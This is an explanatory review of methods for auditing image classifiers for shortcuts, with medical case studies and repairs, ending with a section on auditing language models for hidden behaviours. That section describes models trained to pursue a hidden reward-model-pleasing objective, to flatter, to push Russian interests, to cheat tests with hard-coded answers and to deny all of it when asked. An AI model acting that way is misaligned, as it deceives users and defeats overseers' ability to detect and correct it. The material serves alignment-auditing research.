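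A saliency map is better than a concept audit for locating the evidence behind one prediction. Most concept audits return a phrase with no position, and a phrase can't identify a mark that nobody has a word for. Occlusion is a sensible first choice of saliency method because it did best against the edge detector and doesn't need the target model's weights.

Concept audits are better than heatmaps at naming a pattern across many errors. With heatmaps, someone has to look through hundreds of pictures and notice what the highlighted areas share. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) automates part of this by dividing pictures into meaningful segments and summarising how much each kind of segment influences the classification. But the segments need labels, so the method requires a vocabulary, which ordinary heatmaps do not.

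Neither approach reliably finds a fault that nobody suspects. A heatmap can help only if the developer has a picture with the trigger and recognises the highlighted area as a problem. A fixed list of concepts helps only if it includes the fault. Methods that create their own images or try thousands of phrases have the best record, but on planted faults. Both methods with perfect scores in the competition compared the faulty network with a sound one.

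To confirm a suspected fault, a developer should test the concept directly, with TCAV or preferably with a counterfactual test. A heatmap can add support if the developer computes it for the class linked to the suspected signal, on pictures that contain the signal. A heatmap alone isn't enough, because heatmaps often highlight a conspicuous tag even when the target model doesn't use it.

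## What have concept audits found in medical AI?

Most of the tests described so far used planted faults, but several teams have also audited medical classifiers whose faults nobody knew in advance. These classifiers included two phone apps for checking moles.

### A vocabulary for skin

MONET, the dermatology tool that picked out the orange stickers, is a version of CLIP trained further on 105,550 skin images with accompanying text. About half came from research articles and the rest from 55 medical textbooks. Nature Medicine published the study in 2024, but the figures below come from the 2023 preprint.

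A CLIP score means little by itself, so MONET compares how similar an image is to two sentences. One is a sentence such as "This is a skin image of erythema" (redness, usually from inflammation), and the other is the same sentence without the last word. The more the first similarity exceeds the second, the higher MONET scores the image for erythema.

The developers checked these scores against SkinCon, a dataset in which dermatologists recorded 48 concepts. MONET's AUC, a measure of how reliably images with a concept score above images without it, averaged 0.766 across the 21 concepts with enough examples. CLIP and a classifier trained on SkinCon's own labels both averaged 0.692. The preprint describes MONET as outperforming such classifiers, but on the code page, suinleelab's *MONET*, which cites the published paper, the developers say only that it performs "competitively" with them.

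### From a weak cluster to a list of suspects

MONET's audit needs the target's predictions but not its internals. Like Domino, it groups images first and names the groups afterwards. A program sorts the test images into clusters by appearance and marks every cluster on which the target's accuracy is below its overall accuracy. For each of these weak clusters, it finds the most similar cluster on which the target does better than average. It then scores each concept:

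(average vector of weak cluster − average vector of strong cluster) · vector of the concept.

A high score means the concept is more present in the weak cluster. The program drops concepts that are barely present there and ranks the rest. If the target makes errors on one cluster of moles but not on a similar one, and the clusters differ mainly in redness, then redness is a possible cause.

To test the audit, the developers trained classifiers on 500 malignant images that all showed a concept, such as crust, and 500 benign images that did not. When they reversed the pattern in the test images, the average AUC fell from 0.779 to 0.458, worse than guessing. They ran 20 repetitions for each of five concepts, for a total of 100 settings. The table shows how often the audit identified the planted concept.

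| | Ranked first | In the top two | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONET | 59% | 80% | 89% |
| CLIP | 27% | 52% | 66% |

The scoring was generous because each setting had about 20 weak clusters, and the audit succeeded if the list for any one of them included the planted concept. Concepts accidentally linked to the label also counted, so each setting had two right answers on average. An auditor that drew concepts at random from a list of 48, separately for each of 20 clusters, would rank a right answer first at least once in about 57% of settings and in the top three in about 93%. Real lists overlap between clusters, so MONET had fewer chances to find a right answer by luck. Its percentages are still weak evidence by themselves, but its lead over CLIP is more informative because both were tested on the same clusters. All 100 classifiers had a planted fault, so the test can't measure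 a false positive rate.

### Red lesions in Vienna and Barcelona

The developers also used MONET to examine a common problem, where a classifier works well in one hospital but badly in another. They trained a classifier on images from the Medical University of Vienna to recognise malignant lesions. Its AUC was 0.885 on other images from Vienna but 0.707 on images from the Hospital Clínic de Barcelona.

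MONET had already compared the malignant and benign images within each hospital. Redness was the concept that differed most between the two hospitals. It was associated with malignant lesions in Barcelona and with benign ones in Vienna, so a classifier trained in Vienna could learn to treat redness as a sign that a lesion is benign.

Its errors in Barcelona fit this explanation. For several weak clusters, MONET returned terms such as "erythema" and "salmon", and in one of them the classifier called 55 of 74 malignant lesions benign. When the developers swapped the hospitals, AUC fell from 0.844 to 0.741. The terms for the worst cluster then included "pinkish", "erythema" and "red", and the classifier called 103 of its 197 benign lesions malignant.

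But redness can't explain everything. For the classifier trained in Vienna, the terms for the worst cluster were "blue", "black", "gray", "pigmented" and "flat-topped". Also, about 18% of the lesions in Vienna are malignant, compared with 50% in Barcelona. A classifier trained in Vienna may therefore tend to predict "benign" whatever the colour, and one trained in Barcelona may tend to predict "malignant". Unless the choice of threshold corrected for these tendencies, they would produce the same two kinds of error. A developer could test the effect of redness by making the images redder or less red and checking whether the predictions change.

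### Five melanoma classifiers and two dermatologists

DeGrave and colleagues ran a colour test of this kind in their audit of five classifiers. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. ModelDerm is an academic classifier, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic system, and the fifth classifier is modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition. All five did poorly on a set of photographs with varied skin tones that none of them had been trained on.

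The team trained ten image generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. An altered photograph had to change the prediction and look real, and the generator had to be able to turn it back into something close to the original. An earlier version of the technique also rewarded images for resembling typical malignant or benign ones, which led to changes that did not affect the prediction. The team removed that reward to avoid such changes.

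The two dermatologists compared the versions of each photograph without knowing which one the classifier had called malignant. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new terms. The audit used 192 photographs and five classifiers, which made 960 pairs. Each dermatologist needed about 30 minutes for 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours for all 960.

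The table lists some of the differences they found. Dermoscopic images are close-ups taken through a special magnifier, and clinical images come from an ordinary camera.

| Change in the image | Effect on the predictions | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Recognised sign |
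| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones | Not an established sign |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in clinical images | Could be lighting, camera settings or skin tone |

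Darker lesions were the most frequent difference for every classifier. Darker surrounding skin had its strongest effect on the competition-style classifier, which had trained only on images of light skin. The generators can't separate skin tone from lighting, but an effect from either would be a problem because cameras often reproduce dark skin less well.

To check the finding about pinkness, the team used a fixed formula to shift the colours of 20,260 real images. Pinker images got more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. In *More than skin deep*, an Allen School news article about the study, DeGrave calls such dependencies spurious associations that nobody would want in a clinic. The team could not confirm the other features in the same way because no tool could reliably change a single feature, such as a pigment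 network, without changing anything else.

The altered images also helped explain individual errors. Scanoma called one benign lesion malignant partly because of its dark, irregular pigmentation, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy. It raised another false alarm partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, a reason that is much harder to defend.

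This audit provides better evidence about causes than MONET's clusters, but it depends on what two people can see and describe. It also provides little evidence about anything rare in the photographs, such as patches. The published version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (Nature Biomedical Engineering, 2023).

Rahman and colleagues later found more evidence that pigmentation matters. When they increased pigmentation in generated images, the melanoma score rose in all 21 classifiers they tested, each trained on one of two datasets. For the 15 trained on the first dataset, the log-odds of melanoma rose by 3.12 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 23. The response was about four times as large as in classifiers trained on shuffled labels. However, the same adjustment changed blue-whitish veil even more than pigmentation,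 so the classifiers may have responded to both.

### Eyeliner and bedside X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues' generators can change several features at once, whereas StylEx, a method from Google, is designed to change one at a time. Its image generator has many internal settings, each tending to control one visual property. A program turns each setting up and down for many images and keeps the settings that change the classifier's prediction most. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then views the altered images and discusses what each property is and why it might help the classifier.

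*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight tasks with photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. Some of the properties it found were textbook signs, such as cataract spokes, widened retinal veins in smokers and an enlarged heart. These served as a check that the method can find what doctors already know.

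Other properties had little to do with the body. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, which is common in women of reproductive age. It was also associated with a higher predicted probability that the patient was female, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex. For chest X-rays, the exposure of the image affected whether the classifier labelled it abnormal. The panel attributed this to hospitals often X-raying their sickest patients in bed with portable machines, whose images vary more in quality. Methods that look for unusual images may miss this kind of problem because they have difficulty detecting subtle variations in how an image was taken, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*.

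One lead shows how much checking a finding may need. A classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays was less likely to predict "Black" when the collarbones sat higher, as they do in bedside X-rays. The panel would have expected the opposite, based on hospitalisation rates. But in this dataset, the ratio of White to Black patients was higher among bedside X-rays than standing ones. In a later summary with the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report that this difference is consistent with the effect. It is still a correlation in one dataset, and the team stresses that StylEx produces hypotheses and doesn't establish causes.

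The experts could not interpret every property, even when they could see the image change. The generator also works best on standardised images and poorly on ordinary skin photographs, where background, distance and lighting vary. Later work has moved to diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. The method in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* turns a healthy retina into a diseased one by adding lesions while preserving the blood vessels and optic disc.

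Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) adapted error grouping to hospital data in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*. They looked for groups of chest X-rays on which a model performs poorly, using other information as well as the images. They report that this combination generally gives a more comprehensive audit than a single source.

### Ink under the wrong name

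Newer medical systems may be general models that take images and text and answer in words. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, audited two such models from the OpenFlamingo family. They used CLIP to score how well each skin photograph matched about 20,000 common English words and a list of medical terms. They then turned each word or term into a concept direction, as in TCAV, and measured how the probability of the answer "malignant" changed along it.

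The concepts "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) were among those that raised this probability. But the photographs that scored highest for both showed blue or purple ink, the same markings that misled the classifier in the 2019 experiment, so a developer who trusted the names would have looked for bruises instead of ink.

The audit also suggested that the effect of ink depended on the patient's skin tone and on the prompt. To check this, the team added purple dots to generated pictures of plain skin. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy on both light and dark skin. When it contained examples, the dots raised it only on dark skin. A developer who tested only one prompt or one skin tone could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

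For one of the models, words such as "collar", "neck" and "teeth" lowered the predicted probability of malignancy. When the team tested this with generated pictures, the model was less likely to classify faces, necks and scalps as malignant than plain skin. This could lead to missed cancers on those parts of the body, and a heatmap would hardly show evidence spread so widely across the image.

Janizek and colleagues also tested whether counting which concepts accompany a model's answers can mislead an auditor. They trained models on pictures of simple shapes in which one feature counted against a label, then audited them with pictures in which the same feature went with that label. A method that used only CLIP scores and the model's answers, which they compare to MONET's audit, got the direction of the feature's effect right in 18% of 60 trials. Their own method got it right in 92%. A hospital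 that uses its own images to audit a model it has bought could face the same problem, because those images may contain correlations that the training data did not. The more accurate method needs access to the model's internals, which the makers of commercial models rarely share, and it failed on features defined by their position in the picture.

### Better vocabularies, and whose labels they copy

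A specialised image-text model might have recognised the ink as ink. In *DermFM-Zero*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to MONET on more than four million skin images and image-text pairs. When it ranked images by how well they matched "pigment network", 94% of the top 50 showed one, compared with 80% for MONET and 52% for CLIP. For "streaks", the figures were 64%, 58% and 22%. The team also used the model's concepts to examine its own features, including some that respond to rulers, ink and hair. *Derm1M* (2025) describes a collection of about a million dermatology image-text pairs and proposes using such data to audit other models.

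More data won't help if the labels all miss the same things. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, the dataset that MONET's developers used as their answer key. Among images of the same disease, dermatologists had marked erythema (redness) far less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. For example, if they had marked it in half of the light-skin images, they would have marked it in about 15% of the dark-skin images. Erythema is harder to see on dark skin, so the dermatologists may have missed it in some images.

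A model trained on SkinCon's labels repeated the same pattern of missing labels on new images. An audit using such a model would tend to reproduce those gaps rather than reveal them. The finding also weakens the reassuring result reported for MONET, that it recognises concepts about equally well on all skin tones. That evaluation used SkinCon's labels as the correct answers, so redness that both the dermatologists and MONET overlooked would have counted as correct.

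### How much remains unexplained

These field audits have produced leads that developers can check, and the teams checked several, including the pink tint and the purple dots. But nobody has a complete list of the faults in Scanoma or in Google's X-ray classifier, so we can't tell what share of them an audit found. A short list of findings could mean that the classifier has few faults or that the auditor missed most of them.

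Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, offer a partial answer. Their method looks at how the activity in one layer of the target varies from image to image, and divides this variation into shares:

shares of the listed concepts + share of the diagnosis + unexplained share = 1.

If two concepts tend to occur together, the method assigns their shared variation to the one that explains it best. This reduces the risk of mistaking a concept that merely accompanies the real cause for the cause itself.

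The team tested this on a skin-cancer classifier whose training images did not contain one artefact, the outline of a microscope lens. In the audit images, they added the artefact to varying proportions of the melanomas and to nothing else. A linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be read from the classifier's internal activity, assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, although the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. When the team trained other classifiers with the artefact in up to 90% of the melanoma images, ICON's figure rose to 43%.

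Another audit examined a model for recognising binge drinkers from brain scans, which was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a list of 30 concepts, ICON identified the patient's sex as a shortcut, and separate checks supported this. The linear probe gave no clear answer.

An auditor can use the unexplained share to report that its list of concepts may be inadequate. A large share can mean that the target relies on a shortcut missing from the list, or that it represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't detect. A developer has to investigate further to find out which.

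## Does acting on the diagnosis repair the model?

If ink makes a melanoma classifier call benign moles malignant, the classifier should do better on inked moles once it stops relying on ink. A repair can therefore test an audit's diagnosis. SAIA and CB-SLICE only describe the fault, but other teams have also changed the target model and measured whether it did better on the failing group.

### Worst-group accuracy

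Overall accuracy can hide a repair just as it hides a fault. Researchers therefore divide the test set into groups by label and suspected concept, and report

worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy in any group.

The table shows an invented classifier before and after a repair.

| Group | Photographs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no ink | 800 | 760 (95%) | 760 (95%) |
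| Benign, ink | 20 | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| Melanoma, ink | 100 | 97 (97%) | 97 (97%) |
| Melanoma, no ink | 80 | 60 (75%) | 60 (75%) |

Overall accuracy barely moves, from 92.5% to 93.1%, while worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 70%. That 30-point gain comes from six photographs, so worst-group accuracy is noisy when the group is small. Average group accuracy, which counts all four groups equally, rises from 76.8% to 84.3% and is a steadier measure. Both group measures depend on someone having chosen the right groups, so this table won't show whether the classifier also relies on, for example, rulers.

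### Adding data for the failing group

The most direct repair is to collect pictures that break the correlation, such as benign moles with ink. HiBug2 can suggest which combinations to look for. If such pictures are rare, a developer can make them.

Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, introduced DISC, which diagnoses and repairs a classifier while it is still learning. It uses a bank of 224 concepts, each with 200 pictures from an image generator. DISC sorts the training pictures into clusters and measures how strongly each cluster would push the classifier to associate a concept with a class. The shape of a cat should matter about equally everywhere, but a bed may matter a lot in indoor pictures and hardly at all in outdoor ones. DISC treats a concept whose influence varies widely as spurious. If it finds that "bed" goes with "cat", it blends pictures of beds into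 pictures of dogs:

new picture = λ × dog picture + (1 − λ) × bed picture,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The label stays "dog", so a bed becomes a less reliable sign of a cat. DISC repeats the diagnosis on every pass through the training data.

The table compares it with ordinary training, with simple data augmentation (altering the training pictures without any diagnosis), and with Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups where the classifier does badly. The figures are worst-group accuracy, except for skin lesions, where they are AUC.

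| | Ordinary training | Simple augmentation | Group DRO | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 62.1% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 76.4% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 32.3% | 35.7% | 30.8% | 36.1% |
| ISIC (skin lesions), AUC | 36.4% | 38.9% | 36.4% | 55.1% |

Simple augmentation achieved about half of DISC's gain on Waterbirds and nearly all of it on the satellite images, without identifying any concepts. On Waterbirds, the team also gave extra weight to the rare groups, which may account for part of the remaining gain. The skin-lesion result is the most impressive because only one other method came close, at 45.5%, but DISC's AUC of 55.1% is still only slightly better than guessing.

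### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the target's last layer, using a small set with the same number of pictures from each group. It assumes that the target has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight. The developer needs to know each picture's group to build the balanced set.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to work out the groups. It subtracts the average inner activity for misclassified pictures of a class from the average for correctly classified ones, and maps the difference into the vector space of an image-text model. It then retrieves the captions or radiology sentences closest to the result. For landbirds, these were mostly descriptions of birds in bamboo forests. GPT-4o receives only the sentences, not the pictures, and proposes concepts the target may depend on. For each concept,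 LADDER tags the pictures, builds a balanced set and retrains a separate copy of the last layer on it. Each new picture is classified by the copy whose concept fits it best.

LADDER raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 62.2% to 88.9% on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known shortcut was gender. The best competing methods in the main comparison reached 88.2% and 88.1%, so LADDER's advantage on these datasets was small. It was larger on one set of mammograms, where LADDER raised accuracy from 45.6% to 82.5% and the best competitor reached 68.1%. On chest X-rays, the worst group was patients with a collapsed lung but no chest tube. A tube is part of the treatment, so diagnosis matters most for these patients. Accuracy for them rose from 60.3% to 76.2%.

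The team also applied the same repair to groups found by Domino and by another method, Facts. LADDER's groups led to higher worst-group accuracy in every experiment. Because only the diagnosis differed, this comparison is better evidence about the diagnosis than the headline gains are.

### Suppressing a concept without retraining

A hospital may have no way to retrain a classifier it uses. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, tested a repair that leaves the target's weights alone, although it does need access to its inner activity. Like *CRAFT*, their method breaks this activity down into recurring patterns, which serve as concepts. For each misclassified picture, it computes how the activity would have to change to favour the correct label, and checks which concepts appear or disappear as a result. If the correction adds "sea" to a waterbird that the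 target missed, the target was probably relying on the sea. The same is true if the correction removes "sea" from a landbird that the target took for a waterbird. The bias score of a concept is

½ × (net share of missed waterbirds that gain it + net share of false waterbirds that lose it).

The method flags concepts that score above 0.55. When the target model processes a new picture, a program subtracts the flagged concepts from the model's activity and scales the remainder up to the original strength. As a control, the team suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

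| | No repair | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence for the diagnosis, because suppressing random concepts didn't help. The CelebA result is weaker evidence, because the control varied by ±17.9 points.

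Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour usually matches their label. The flagged concepts correlated with colour, but suppressing them made the model perform even worse on its worst group. Vitry and colleagues think that the same concepts also carried information about the digit's shape. A failed repair therefore doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. On CelebA, the flagged concepts correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to represent hair, eyes and lips, but suppressing them still helped.

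The method can also damage a sound model. When the team trained classifiers on randomly coloured digits, the audit still flagged one or two concepts on average. Suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one set of audit pictures and to 75.5% with another. Retraining usually works better where it is possible. The team cites a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds for DFR, a retraining method, though that result used a larger network and known group labels.

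### Repairs in medical models

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnosis and repair for skin images, pictures of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Its framework clusters heatmaps or the model's internal activity to find unusual behaviour. An expert then decides whether a cluster reflects a fault, such as reliance on sticking plasters, or a valid but rarely used medical sign. From a few examples, the program computes a concept direction and ranks the remaining images by it, so people can find more examples and refine the direction.

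The team tried several repairs. P-ClArC removes the concept direction from the target's inner activity. RR-ClArC instead retrains the target with a penalty:

loss = prediction error + λ × S(x)²,

where S(x) is essentially the sensitivity that TCAV measures, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target can reduce the penalty only by responding less to the concept.

The team tested the repairs by inserting an artefact, such as the black circular border of a microscope image, into test pictures from every class. This measures reliance on the artefact more directly than worst-group accuracy does, because the same artefact appears whatever the class. All the repairs improved accuracy on these pictures, but they were incomplete. After one repair, a skin classifier was right on 87% of clean pictures and 60% of those with the border. The sensitivity score is less convincing as evidence for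 RR-ClArC, which trains the target model to lower that score.

Pahde and colleagues warn of "collateral damage" when a direction represents more than the unwanted concept. A skin classifier may represent colours that indicate a dangerous lesion together with natural variation in skin tone, so removing one could affect the other. A variant of P-ClArC limits the damage by changing only pictures that appear to contain the artefact.

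### Which repairs work with very little data?

A hospital may not have the hundreds of pictures from rare groups that benchmarks often include. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repairs under harsher conditions. Eight of its nine settings had 800 training pictures, with only eight from each rare group, and 200 validation pictures, with only two from each. The ninth used a small collection of ovarian follicle images as it was.

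The five repairs were DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). CFKD alters training pictures until the target model changes its answer. A teacher, normally a human expert but in this study a model trained on balanced data, then checks whether the answer should have changed. For example, if darkening a watermark makes the target model classify a face as smiling, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling" and the altered picture joins the training data.

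The table gives worst-group accuracy in six of the settings. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling, one rare group | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair, two rare groups | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
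| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tumour tissue, two rare groups | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Tumour tissue, one rare group | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings and the highest worst-group accuracy in four. It failed on tumour tissue with one rare group, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because judging the altered pictures takes expert knowledge. Others need to confirm CFKD's lead, because both researchers have co-authored papers on it and its teacher was trained on balanced data that the other methods did not use.

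DFR did badly with only eight pictures per group, because the target had usually memorised them and there was almost no error left to learn from. On the follicles, with 93 pictures per group, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy. Its inventors recommend using pictures that the target has not seen, which this comparison did not allow.

Choosing the best version of a repair was also difficult. With two validation pictures from a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a bad version can get both right by luck. On the squares with two rare groups, RR-ClArC reached 53.6% with the true group labels and 75.2% with automatically generated ones, although the two sets were nearly identical. A 20-point difference between two repairs may therefore mean little under these conditions.

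SpRAy, a program that clusters heatmaps, generated the automatic labels. It was reliable only for the squares, where the shortcut was background brightness. In four of the nine settings, it produced no usable labels, even when people drew the cluster boundaries by hand. Most of the repairs depend on such labels, so they may be unusable in practice when the diagnosis is weak.

### What a successful repair proves

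A repair can work for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. The gains from simple augmentation suggest that new pictures help by adding variety, whatever concept they show. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the concepts DISC had chosen with random ones. DISC did better with its own choices, which supports its diagnoses. But when they kept the initial diagnosis instead of updating it, the repair did worse than one using random concepts on the satellite images and the skin lesions. The classifier relied less on the concepts DISC had flagged, but its reliance on others could grow, which a developer who measured only the flagged concepts would miss.

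A successful repair also does not show that the auditor named the problem correctly. The team removed "bed" and "sofa" from the concept bank and reran DISC on the cat and dog images. Its top three concepts changed from "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain" to "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley", yet worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2%. For skin lesions, "stripes" seems to have stood in for rulers. These substitutes were close enough for the repair to work, but a clinic that took "stripes" literally would be misled into looking for striped skin.

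The main flaws in benchmarks such as Waterbirds and CelebA are well known, so a team can adjust its method until it fixes them, and the method may then do little elsewhere. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 27 points on Waterbirds, but on the satellite images and skin lesions it was no better than ordinary training. Scoring against one known flaw may also penalise an auditor for finding a different one. In the reproducibility study, SpRAy grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour had become a second shortcut in their small training set, but they had no labels to check this.

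A better test would compare several repairs of the same classifier. To test the ink diagnosis, a developer could add 200 pictures of benign moles with ink to the training data of one copy, 200 of ordinary benign moles to another, and 200 of benign moles with a randomly chosen feature, such as hair, to a third. If ink was the cause, the first copy should improve most on new pictures of inked benign moles, and adding ink to a clean photograph should change its predictions less than before. The developer should repeat the training several times, since one run may succeed by luck, and check for new errors on melanomas and on pictures with other features, such as rulers. Ideally, the new pictures would come from another clinic, so that the classifier can't succeed by learning a different habit of the first clinic.

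## Can AI auditors find hidden behaviours in language models?

Auditors of image classifiers could start from a list of errors, but an auditor of a language model often has no such list. It has to look for behaviour, such as flattery, that may become clear only from comparing many replies. The auditor can also question the model about the behaviour, but the reply may be a false denial.

Some behaviours also appear only in certain circumstances. An auditor will soon notice that a chatbot flatters everyone, but one that flatters only the employees of a certain company will seem normal until a user mentions working there.

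### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the auditing game in 2025 to test whether auditors can find hidden behaviours. One team plants a behaviour in a language model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the planted objective, which was to please the reward models that score a chatbot's replies during training. The target model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 odd preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of replies that recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the target model to act on 47 of these preferences and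 to hide that it was doing so.

A team could easily notice the chocolate and still miss the objective that linked it to the advice about doctors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier work on this game depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented study. Someone who only chats with a commercial model doesn't have that access.

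People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. It is also hard to recruit enough expert auditors to compare methods statistically. Researchers therefore began replacing the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

### An agent in place of the teams

An investigator agent works in the same kind of loop as SAIA, but it questions the target instead of showing it pictures. It forms a hypothesis from the replies, tests it with new questions and writes a report. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, gives an example from the same game. A tool that reads the target's internal activity led the agent to suspect that the target recommends bottled water too often. The agent confirmed this by questioning the target.

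The agent won the game in only 13% of runs, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be too high because the developers had used the same game while improving the agent. Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious conversations it returned.

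Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the game with a newer agent and found that more access can make an auditor worse. Agents that could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with full access mostly searched data from the later stages of training, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to come from there.

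### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single game tests an auditor on only one objective. *AuditBench* contains 56 targets, all based on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each. One target defers to users even when they are wrong, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply outputs the answers the tests expect.

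The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Some targets learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour as something evaluators had observed in the model. The team then trained every target not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained targets to imitate evasive replies, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. This produced 56 targets, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions.

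The training against confessions worked. In the first version of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before this training, targets that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations admitted it about 9% of the time when asked, and those that had learned it from documents did so about 51% of the time. After the stronger training method, the rates fell to about 1% and 2% respectively.

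The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It can always chat with the target and set the instructions the target receives before a conversation. It keeps a log of its observations and a list of candidate behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it must narrow its findings to ten guesses. Another language model then checks whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. The team ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

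Allowing ten guesses makes success much easier, since only one has to be right and wrong guesses aren't penalised. An auditor that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without contacting the target. The agent doesn't know the list, but flattery and excessive deference are well-known faults of chatbots, so it might guess them without any evidence. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for judging how far to trust a report. There is also no false positive rate, because every target has a planted behaviour.

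### Which tools helped

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. It reliably found behaviours that show up in most conversations, such as flattery and self-promotion. Sheshadri and colleagues then added one tool at a time. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
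| User messages written by the target, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools take the target out of its usual role. In text completion, it continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user. With the second tool, it writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the reply and the target continues from there. Given any one of these techniques without the auxiliary model, the agent succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with chat alone. The auxiliary model improved results by writing 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returning all the replies.

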